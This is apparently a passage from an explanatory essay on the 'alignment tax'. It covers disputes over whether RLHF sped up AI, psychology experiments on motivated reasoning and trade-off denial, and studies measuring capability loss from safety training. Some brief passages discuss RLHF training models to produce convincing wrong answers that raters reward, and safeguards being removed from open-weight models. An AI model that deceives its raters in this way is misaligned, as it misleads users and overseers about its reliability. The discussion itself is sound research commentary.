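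It's also doubtful that RLHF inherently improves safety. Another reader pointed out that RLHF could train a model to find and remove spam accounts, if people rated how well it did that, or to write more convincing spam, if they rated how human the messages sounded and how much they wanted to buy the product. RLHF trains a model to do more of whatever the raters reward, so it is a safety technique when they reward good behaviour.

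A third reader objected to averaging costs across alignment methods. Even if 90% of the methods raised capability cheaply, this reader would still say there was an alignment tax, because a developer has to pay for the other 10%. The same reader said that money spent on alignment is a tax whenever the developer knows a cheaper way to get the same capability. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. If so, companies won't need much persuading to use them. Advocates will mostly have to argue for the other 10%, and a long list of profitable techniques is a poor guide to what those will cost.

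Another objection was that a future system pursuing its own goal, A, would be worse at achieving A if it also had to serve B. AE Studio's answer was to build other people's interests into what the system wants, so that B is no longer an outside constraint. This could well make the system safer and easier to work with. But a system that cares about bystanders will still reject a plan that would hurt them, so a customer who wanted only A would get less of it.

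### Rare and hidden failures

The spreadsheet mistake is the kind that ordinary customer feedback can fix. Other failures are so rare that they hardly affect a product's average quality. Suppose a model spoils one task in 100 by misreading instructions and does something disastrous in one task in a million. If the developer collects ratings on 50,000 randomly chosen tasks, it will see about 500 ordinary mistakes but have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one disaster. Yet if customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

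Suppose that a team has a month and can fix only one of these problems. The ordinary mistake happens 10,000 times as often, so a company that considers only its own losses will fix the disaster first only if each disaster costs it more than 10,000 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Some disasters do, and then the safer choice is also the more profitable one. But if most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, the company won't count that harm. Improving average quality and protecting against the worst cases both count as making the model "do what people want", but they compete for the same researchers, computing power and time.

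Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, treats rare failures as a separate research problem. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he lists the kinds of future work he finds most exciting. One is making models robust when the acceptable failure rate is small compared with the number of training examples. Another is getting correct answers in areas where human raters can't easily judge them.

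In a discussion of *Alignment Is Capability* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter called godelski argued that RLHF trains models to deceive, because raters can't penalise an error they don't recognise, so a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one. GavCo, who was defending the essay, replied that the ability to deceive is different from *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pretends during training to have values it doesn't have. An AI that could never deceive anyone couldn't play a bluffing game, and GavCo saw no plausible way for current training to produce a model that fakes its entire character. This answers the fear of a scheming model, but not godelski's original point. A model can still learn to satisfy its raters without being right, and its users may then overestimate how useful it is.

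A reader of AE Studio's essay went further and said that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. AE Studio called this "empirically false" for current models, saying that without RLHF and similar techniques, leading models would by default tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or build a bomb. Christiano replied to the same objection that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the failures, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic cases of a model misleading its supervisors. Both replies are reasonable defences of using RLHF, but neither shows that the failures it leaves behind also hurt sales.

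### Why safe AI could still be harder to build

An alignment technique can improve capability and still leave safe AI harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous system would take ten years to build and a safe one fifteen, and a new alignment technique improves models enough to take two years off both. The technique has a negative alignment tax, but the dangerous system still arrives five years before the safe one, and everyone has two years less to prepare.

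A reader of AE Studio's 2024 essay made this point in a reply that separated several things people call the alignment tax. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average even though the nearest safe AI is harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. The reader thought it "way too hasty" to call such a situation optimistic. AE Studio agreed that a favourable average doesn't by itself justify optimism. It said it was celebrating only techniques whose safety and capability benefits are inseparable, not every capability gain from alignment research. The best case it could imagine was a technique that would eliminate the risk of human extinction and improve capability so much that every competitor had to adopt it. Such a technique would close the gap in difficulty between building safe and dangerous AI. RLHF isn't one, since AE Studio itself says RLHF probably won't work for much more advanced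 systems.

Whether safety work raises capability is therefore a different question from whether raising capability in this way is good for safety. The usual framework for the second question is *differential technological development*. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some AI researchers use the idea to defend their work. They concede that their work advances capability but say it advances alignment more.

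Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, rejects most arguments of this form in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning an AGI will take 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once could do 900 of them in a few years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve all four in parallel. But if a research programme completes the 900 person-years of easily divided work and brings AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain, and none of the four problems gets solved in time. The programme would make success impossible even though it completed 90% of the alignment research and advanced capability only slightly.

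The numbers are invented, and the result holds only if there are problems that extra people can't speed up. Christiano instead expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If that's right, early years are worth much less than Soares assumes.

A commenter on the note explained that such disputes are hard to settle because most of the ways research might help with alignment lie in the future. A researcher can therefore conclude that almost any project is good or bad on balance, and will tend to conclude that their own is good. The commenter called this "a classic case of suspicious and surprising convergence". The warning also applies to Soares, who makes an exception for some theoretical research on the foundations of agency, a subject closely associated with MIRI. Soares's reasons are that the people who do this research are less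 likely to publish advances that speed up AI, and that most other AI researchers are paying attention to something else.

Successful alignment can also help people who want to do harm. A model that reliably does what its user wants is a better product, but it is also more dangerous if the user wants a weapon. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that developers can easily adapt the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones. Aligning one company's model does little to make other companies' models safe, and a model's safeguards may be removed once its weights are public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

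### The dispute over whether RLHF research sped up AI

RLHF is the main success story for the idea that safety improves capability. Some people regret that alignment researchers developed it, because it improved capability. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and still defends doing so. The aim was to get a simple method working, so that researchers could study its failures and move on to harder problems. Several more ambitious proposals need the same components, including a model that learns from expensive human judgments.

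Christiano gives several reasons for thinking that the harm was small. RLHF wasn't very important commercially in early 2023, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Other people would have developed it anyway. Avoiding it would also have created an *overhang*, a stock of unused potential that leads to faster and more sudden progress later. In a footnote added much later, Christiano makes a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

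Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this far too low. ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka believed that RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3. He put ChatGPT's effect at the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that it mattered more that ChatGPT talked directly to the public and was easy to try, and that most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out soon, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if every decision by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were credited with an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the growth that actually happened.

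AE Studio's case and Christiano's defence are in tension. AE Studio says that RLHF improved models so much that no company could compete without it, while Christiano says that a simpler method would have done nearly as well. The stronger RLHF is as an example of a negative alignment tax, the more its inventors probably did to speed up AI. AE Studio can accept this because it thinks powerful AI is coming in any case, but a researcher who wants to slow AI down can't use both arguments.

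Habryka also recalled arguing about this with other people over the previous two years. They had denied that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, but had said that the work might well not happen without them. If they were wrong on the first point, the second makes them more responsible for the result. Christiano claimed that others would have developed RLHF anyway. The more likely a researcher thinks it is that somebody else would do the work, the more they should discount both its benefits and its harms, by the same proportion. A commenter on Ngo's essay said that the idea that speeding everything up makes it safer could only be supported by "a kind of accounting fraud", which counts the good effects of people's actions as their own and the bad ones as inevitable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes both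 the "others would do it" argument and the overhang argument. It holds that a plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough, because the harm may be much greater than it looks.

Ngo is especially critical of overhang arguments. People defended speeding up algorithms, investment or public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Once safety advocates had found reasons to speed up everything, nothing was left to limit progress. Ngo's history of the period also has examples of projects given convenient labels, such as WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that it was alignment research, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.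 Ngo also says that a desire for prestige and closeness to power distorted his own reasons for joining OpenAI.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, praised Christiano's honesty but thought he had only partly faced the consequences of his work. Nielsen compared practical alignment research to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He argued that alignment research similarly makes AI systems attractive to customers, investors and governments, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous ones. He called this a dilemma and didn't conclude that researchers should stop, because humanity may have no chance of building safe systems without their work.

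The most useful reply to Ngo came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check. The researcher, who has an obvious stake in the question, conceded that alignment progress will almost inevitably speed up commercialisation and that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". But the researcher argued that Ngo would also have to count the research's benefits to show that it did harm on balance. Current models could cause a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck and doubted that anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

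The Anthropic researcher also suggested checking one's motives by asking whether it would be good for every AI developer to have the research. If so, its value doesn't depend on helping one company win. The researcher admitted to publishing less than before, which might be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is routine, and some would reveal details of Anthropic's training methods. Some also makes models more valuable commercially, and publishing that would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race.

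## Experiments on how people judge trade-offs

Several people in the dispute over RLHF accused others, or themselves, of reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, a habit psychologists have studied for decades. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people's wishes influence their beliefs by affecting how they reason, such as which memories they search and how they weigh the evidence. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer use the methods they think most likely to produce it, while those who want to be accurate use the methods they think most appropriate.

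According to *The case for motivated reasoning*, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable. A researcher whose safety method lowers scores by 20 points on every benchmark can't honestly conclude that it doesn't harm performance. But if the method lowers scores on two benchmarks and raises them on three, the researcher can decide that the three matter more. Wishful claims that a safety method doesn't harm performance should therefore be most common where the results are most open to interpretation.

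The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning*, cites research showing that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports an exciting conclusion. He also warns against noticing motivated reasoning only in people one disagrees with.

### Trade-off denial

*Trade-off denial* is the tendency to believe that one's favoured option is better in every respect, even when those respects are largely unrelated. For example, someone might assume that a safety measure is cheap because they approve of it.

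The best-known experiments are about technology. People who think a technology is very risky usually think it has few benefits. In reality, riskier technologies should if anything have greater benefits, because society tends to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggested that people consult a general feeling of like or dislike and derive both judgements from it. They called this shortcut the *affect heuristic*.

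In their first study, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to pesticides. Just over half of the students had about five seconds for each rating. If a quick feeling drives both ratings, hurrying people should strengthen the negative correlation between them. For the average item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07, respectively. The evidence was weaker when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items. These correlations averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

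The second study tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risks would change their view of its benefits, and vice versa. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts all said either that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. It lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Texts about high benefits lowered the perceived risk of all three technologies.

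Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the average shifts in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75. Individual students were much less predictable than these group averages. The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and didn't change in 31%.

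The main result has held up. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publishing their analysis plan. The correlations between group shifts were −0.87 and −0.84. The average changes in the rating the text did not mention were as follows.

| What the text said | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
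|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions came true, but telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse stronger feelings than benefits do, or that people realise a useless technology is unlikely to be dangerous. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect, since participants may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

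If the effect carries over to AI safety, convincing a company that a safeguard removes a serious danger may also lead the company to think the product is better in ways that nobody has measured. An advocate who already likes the safeguard could make the same mistake without being persuaded by anyone.

### When the favoured option is also the moral one

Moral approval can have a similar effect. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the 2015 argument over Nebraska's death penalty. Supporters of a ban said executions were immoral and didn't deter crime. The governor said they were compatible with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. Each side thought it was in a "win–win situation", with both morality and the facts in its favour.

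In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) argue that people often resolve a moral conflict by adjusting what they believe about the consequences. They surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching schoolchildren about condoms. They first asked whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its results, and then asked about its harms and benefits. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. The same pattern appeared for the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a trolley would save several people. Those who thought it was wrong to push him also thought that he was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more.

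A survey can't show which belief came first. People may think the death penalty is wrong because they believe it doesn't work, which would be sensible. To test whether moral views also shape factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto gave people an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other practical consequence. The essays changed readers' moral views, and their factual beliefs moved in the same direction. People who read that capital punishment was inherently wrong became more likely to think that it killed innocent people and failed to prevent crime.

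This is the closest experimental parallel to the wishful win-win claim. A person who becomes convinced that a company has a duty to protect its users, or its AI systems, may come to think that doing so has few drawbacks without learning anything about those drawbacks. The parallel is imperfect because the effect of executions on crime is hard to observe, while a developer can run a benchmark before and after a safety measure. A commentary from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their view of risks, argues that practical arguments are especially easy to distort because they often rest on disputed evidence. It predicts that people who are good at careful reasoning will be better at distorting them.

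The same commentary also discusses political bias. Liu and Ditto found a stronger link between moral and factual beliefs among conservatives, but they called the difference modest, and the link was also significant among liberals. According to the commentary, the wider evidence favours roughly equal bias on both sides, and no single study should settle the matter.

In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) have since found that thinking about values changes factual beliefs. Their preregistered experiment used a nationally representative sample of more than 1,800 Americans. The direction of the change depended on people's existing politics. Paying participants to distort their beliefs had no such effect. An earlier version of the paper suggests that deep values are a stronger motive than money. If so, a sincere campaigner would be more prone to wishful thinking than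 someone with a bonus at stake. But payments in an online experiment are small compared with a founder's shares in an AI company, so the result is weak evidence about incentives on that scale.

Moral commitment doesn't distort every judgement. PsyPost's *Misreading the data* describes research in which people who cared more about gender equality were no more sceptical than others of evidence that hiring was biased in favour of women. One of the researchers had expected them to be more sceptical, because such evidence was unwelcome to campaigners against bias in hiring.

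### Choices people refuse to price

The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term *belief overkill* for the habit of treating every argument as support for the side one favours, even when the arguments are logically independent. An opponent of nuclear power might say that it is dangerous and uneconomic and that it creates few jobs. All three could be true, but the danger gives little reason to expect few jobs. Someone who never finds a point in favour of the other side has probably stopped judging the points separately. The same is true of someone who lists reasons for an AI safety measure and never finds one against it.

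People also have a social reason to deny trade-offs. Liu and colleagues call some values "sacred" or "protected", and people object to weighing these against ordinary costs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when someone does so anyway. In one of his scenarios, a hospital administrator can spend a large sum either on saving a child's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants disapproved of administrators who took a long time to decide, even those who chose to save the child.

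An AI executive is in a similar position when a reporter asks how much safety the company would give up for faster growth. Any number sounds terrible, even though the company makes this trade-off whenever it sets a testing budget. The executive can avoid the question by saying that safety and growth never conflict. The audience may accept this even if the evidence is thin. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found across three studies that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that impartial evidence doesn't support.

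### Win-win denial

People also make the opposite mistake, *win-win denial*, which is the tendency to see a loser in exchanges that benefit both sides. Economists generally assume that a voluntary trade benefits both parties, unless one of them deceives or coerces the other, because neither would otherwise agree to it.

Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, described twelve simple trades to 100 people recruited online and analysed the answers of the 86 who passed their checks. Eight of the trades were purchases, such as a $30 shirt or a $15 haircut, and four were swaps. Participants said whether each party ended up better off, worse off or the same. On average, they said the buyer ended up worse off in 2.54 of the eight purchases and the seller in 0.49. This difference is large by the usual standards of psychology (Cohen's d = 1.11, measured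 in standard deviations).

The study's most striking figure is that 88% of participants gave at least one of the twelve trades a combined gain of zero or less for the two parties. This figure needs some care, because one such answer was enough to count and the swaps produced many of them. For purchases alone, the figure was 61%. The supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021), the later journal article, gives the results for each trade. It reports that 67% of participants thought a $60 massage was good for both parties, 47% thought so of a $2 chocolate bar, and only 29% thought so of swapping a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's one. Seeing no gain in swapping one hamburger for another isn't a serious mistake about economics, but it is harder to defend the 28% of participants who thought the buyer of the chocolate bar lost out.

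The researchers offer two main explanations. One is that people treat money as more valuable than the things it can buy, so whoever receives the money seems to win. The other is that people forget to consider why the buyer wanted the product. The proportion of participants who judged that at least one trade produced no combined gain fell from 88% to 41% when the description gave a specific reason for buying, such as the buyer's love of a singer who had worn the same shirt. It fell to 39% when the description said only that the buyer "wanted the shirt".

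*Win–win denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021) reports four main studies and eight further ones. One of the further studies addressed the concern that participants took "better off" to mean "richer". The researchers explained that they meant any kind of benefit, including pleasure and convenience, and checked whether participants understood. They also kept only the 69 participants who agreed, for every trade, that both parties preferred what they received. These participants still thought the buyer had lost in about 41% of purchases. Asking them about the parties' preferences just before they judged the trade reduced this to 26%.

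Training in economics doesn't reliably prevent the error. In the combined data from 1,188 people, those who said they knew more about economics saw slightly fewer losers, but people who had studied business or economics saw more. Political views made no significant difference.

Negotiators make a related mistake, the *fixed-pie bias*, when they assume that their interests are directly opposed to the other side's. Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found in 1990 that most negotiators in their experiments began with this assumption, although both sides could gain. Those who recognised the shared gains early did better. Suppose an AI company cares mostly about its release date and a regulator mostly about access for outside testers. If they split the difference on both, the company releases a month late and the testers get half the access they wanted. Both would have preferred full access and a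 release on time, but they won't find that deal if each assumes that whatever the other wants must hurt its own interests.

### When to expect each error

The same person can show both trade-off denial and win-win denial because they concern different judgements. In the experiments on trade-off denial, people judge several qualities of one thing they like or dislike, while in those on win-win denial they judge what happens to two parties. Somebody could believe that a safety rule is good in every way, and also that any rule an AI company accepts must be a bad deal for the public.

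The conditions that encourage each error also differ. Time pressure strengthened the link between risk and benefit ratings, and a moral argument was enough to change beliefs about practical results. Win-win denial was strongest when the description gave no reason for the trade, and participants saw the party who paid money as the loser. Asking people to imagine being the buyer did little to help, apparently because they still judged the product by their own tastes. Asking what the buyer believed worked better, reducing the average number of purchases in which the buyer seemed to lose from 2.53 to 1.67 out of eight.

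This suggests how wording could lead people into either error in arguments about AI. "Our safest model yet" encourages general approval of the model, which may make it seem more capable too. "Companies must spend 5% of their budget on safety" describes money leaving the company, which may make it look like the loser even if the spending also prevents expensive failures. An executive who hears that safety campaigners want a measure may assume it will hurt the company, and a campaigner who hears that the company likes it may assume it is useless.

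These are predictions, because none of the experiments described here tested AI developers or asked anyone to estimate what AI safety costs. Most participants were students or people doing online surveys, with nothing to lose by being wrong. Developers know far more about their systems and get feedback from tests and customers, which should correct some errors, but they also have careers and money at stake.

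### What the business case does to listeners

Advocates often use win-win claims because they expect them to persuade, but the evidence from other causes is mixed. Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan studied how large American companies justify their interest in a diverse workforce. They found that companies made the business case, that diversity improves performance, much more often than the fairness case, that it is the right thing to do. Whether diversity really raises profits is a separate question. In a series of experiments, people from groups that such statements are meant to attract then read one of the two cases. LGBTQ+ professionals, women looking for jobs in science and technology, and Black students all expected to feel that they belonged less at a company that made the business case than at one that made the fairness case.

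Georgeac and Rattan argue that the business case makes people worry that the company will see them in terms of their group. Similarly, a safety researcher who hears that an employer values safety because it sells may wonder whether the employer will still value it if it stops selling. But the experiments measured what people expected to feel after reading a statement, not whether they took the job or stayed in it. Researchers would also have to test whether customers and investors react differently from the people the policy is meant to help.

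Many employees who want their managers to act on social issues assume that managers respond only to economic arguments. David Mayer and colleagues found that moral language could be more effective, particularly when the employee connected it to the organisation's own values and mission. An engineer at a company founded to make AI safe may therefore do better by citing that purpose than by producing a doubtful sales forecast. A manager who agreed only because of the forecast has no reason to continue if it is wrong.

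### What a motive proves

These experiments do not show that a particular win-win claim is false, and they cannot establish whether a particular person's judgment is biased. Even in Finucane and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the people persuaded by a text then changed their other rating in the predicted direction.

A speaker who overstates the case for a safety measure may not be deceiving themselves. Suppose a head of safety believes that a new test will cost the company 3% of its sales and is worth it. The board cares only about revenue, so the head of safety gives a selective sales pitch that mentions the customers the test will reassure and leaves out the 3%. Asking for the internal estimate would reveal the cost, but teaching this person about motivated reasoning would change nothing. Someone who sincerely believed the test was free would have no such estimate and would need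 to measure the cost.

In both cases, a motive changes how much evidence the speaker's claim provides. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is free. An advocate would call it free 95% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The advocate's claim that it is free should then raise the listener's estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If the advocate would say it 95% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 50%. It shouldn't fall below 50% unless the advocate is more likely to call the safeguard free when it isn't than when it is.

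## Training experiments on the alignment tax

We can't tell from an advocate's motives whether a safety measure involves a tradeoff. If the measure is a kind of training, researchers can test for one fairly directly by training a model for safety and checking what it has become worse at.

### Before, after, subtract

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Take a language model and record its scores on a set of capability tests, such as maths problems, programming tasks and factual questions.
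2. Train the model for safety, typically on thousands of harmful requests paired with the answers it should give.
3. Run the same capability tests again, along with safety tests that show whether the training worked.
4. Subtract the second capability score from the first.

As a formula,

tax = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the model's parameters before and after the safety training, and Φ is the score on the capability tests. A positive tax is a loss and a negative one is a gain. *SAVeR²* uses max(0, Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)) instead, which records every gain as a tax of zero.

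*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 safety examples in two stages. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. The model's score for resisting harmful requests on the StrongREJECT test rose from 44.8 to 95.5. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, fell from 64.3 to 51.9, a tax of 12.4 points. The tax on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, was only 1.4 points.

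The paper's formula starts from a pretrained model, but Alibaba had already trained the "before" model used here to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The 12.4 points therefore measure the loss from a second round of safety training and are little evidence of the loss from the first.

A before-and-after test also can't separate the effects of safety training from those of other changes made in between. A cleaner design is to train two copies of a model, one with safety data and one with ordinary data in its place, and compare them. This takes more computing power, and only two of the studies below used anything like it.

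### Early results

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* in 2021. They found that mild methods, such as a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant at work, did not hurt the performance of large models.

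OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported that RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers then kept training the model on some of its original pretraining text during RLHF. This recovered much of the lost performance, but not all, without making raters like the answers less.

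*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that AE Studio quotes, found that the tax depended on model size. The models that did as well or better after RLHF had 13 and 52 billion parameters. If that trend were general, the tax on ability would have largely disappeared as models grew. Many later experiments can't test this because they use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, below the size at which Bai and colleagues saw gains.

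### Reasoning models

By 2025 researchers were studying the alignment tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025), by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, followed such a model through two stages of training. Reasoning training made the model better at reasoning but less safe, and safety training then restored its safety but made its reasoning worse.

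The result depends on the baseline. Safety training reduces ability relative to the model at the end of reasoning training, but the finished model could still be both more capable and safer than the model was before reasoning training. A developer who reports only the effects of the safety training takes the capability gain from reasoning training for granted and leaves out the safety loss that came with it.

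Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, add that Huang's team tried two safety datasets, and the one that improved the model's safety more also reduced its general ability more. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the idea that larger gains in safety bring larger losses in general ability.

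Other groups then tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes two methods, RealSafe-R1 and R1-Act, that build training examples in which the model reasons about whether a request is safe. A third method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Safety examples with shorter reasoning also gave a better trade-off.

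### Protecting what the model can already do

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats the tax as a kind of forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The paper compares several ways to prevent this. One mixes general training data with the safety data, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Another averages the model's parameters from before and after safety training. A third, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

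The researchers' own method, orthogonal gradient projection, works on each training step. A model learns in many small steps, and for each one the software calculates a *gradient*, which shows how to change every parameter to improve fastest on the current examples. The method also calculates gradients for general ability, using a couple of hundred reference examples of helpfulness and as many of truthfulness. It then removes from each safety step g whatever part lies along those directions:

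g̃ = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

Here the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space of general-ability gradients, and ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ is how far the safety step g moves along each one.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and its maths improved as the first rose and didn't depend on the second. If the best step for safety were (−3, 4), the method would delete the −3 and step by (0, 4), which improves safety slightly more slowly but leaves maths unchanged. If the best step were (3, 4), the method would still delete the 3, giving up an improvement in maths.

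The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both training stages were as follows. The capability score is the average of six tests.

| Training | Resists harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Capability | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8 | 56.9 | – |
| Plain safety training | 95.5 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 54.1 | 2.9 |
| With averaged parameters | 73.4 | 54.5 | 2.4 |
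| With LoRA | 100.0 | 42.9 | 14.1 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

General data and averaging recovered about half of the lost ability, but also lost much of the safety gain. Projection recovered more ability without that loss of safety, so plain safety training had reduced ability more than necessary. This is good evidence that some of the tax is avoidable, though projection didn't eliminate it. The projected model lost 5.2 points on AdvGLUE, a test of language understanding with deliberately confusing inputs, and 2.9 points on MMLU, twice the loss from plain safety training. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 9.6 points on IFEval with projection.

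The paper's headline figure is harder to interpret. Projection raised the "average performance gain" on Qwen from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, four of them safety tests, so a test on which the model started near zero can dominate it. The starting model got only 3.33% right on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Plain safety training cut that to 0.53%, while projection kept it at 3.03%. Those are relative falls of 84% and 9%, and the difference between them accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which projection raised the average. The researchers do warn against relying on the average alone.

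The choice of reference examples matters too. In a run with DPO alone, reference examples of helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while examples of truthfulness brought it up to 3.17%. A developer therefore has to know in advance which abilities it wants to keep. And the extra calculations take time. In the researchers' cost comparison, plain fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and projection 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of what Leike called the performance tax had turned into a development tax. (Mixing in general data took over four hours.)

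### A claim to have eliminated the tax

*SAVeR²* makes a bolder claim for a similar technique, "effectively eliminating the safety tax". It rewards a reasoning model for assessing whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two agree, and offering safe advice when it refuses. Alongside the safety examples, the model practises maths, programming and other reasoning problems. When the safety gradient gₛ conflicts with the reasoning gradient gᵣ, the method removes the conflicting part:

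g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

If the two don't conflict, the minimum is zero and the safety step doesn't change. In the two-parameter example, this method would turn (−3, 4) into (0, 4) but keep (3, 4), which helps with both goals.

The accompanying proof doesn't show that the tax is zero. It shows that the tax can't exceed

(L/2) Σ ηₜ² ‖dₜ‖²

where dₜ is the combined safety and reasoning update at step t, ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales that update, and L limits how sharply reasoning performance can curve. The ceiling is low if the steps are small, but it rises with every step.

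The researchers tested three smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The average score on five tests of maths, programming and knowledge rose by 1.5 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 for the one with 7 billion and rose by 0.5 for the one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Taken at face value, this is a large gain in safety with almost no loss in average performance on the other tests.

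Some individual abilities did get worse. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

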